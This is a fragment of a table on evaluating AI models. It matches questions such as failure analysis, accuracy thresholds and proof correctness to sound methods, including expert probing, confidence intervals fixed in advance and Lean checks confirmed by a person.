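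| How does a model fail? | An expert who asks follow-up questions about suspected weaknesses | Use a separate random sample to estimate how often each failure occurs |
| Is a model's accuracy above a stated level? | New random questions, all marked by hand or scored by machine with a hand-checked correction | Fix the number of questions in advance, and require the whole confidence interval to be above the level |
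| Is this particular proof correct? | Two or more specialists, or a Lean check | With Lean, have a person confirm that the formal statement matches the claim |
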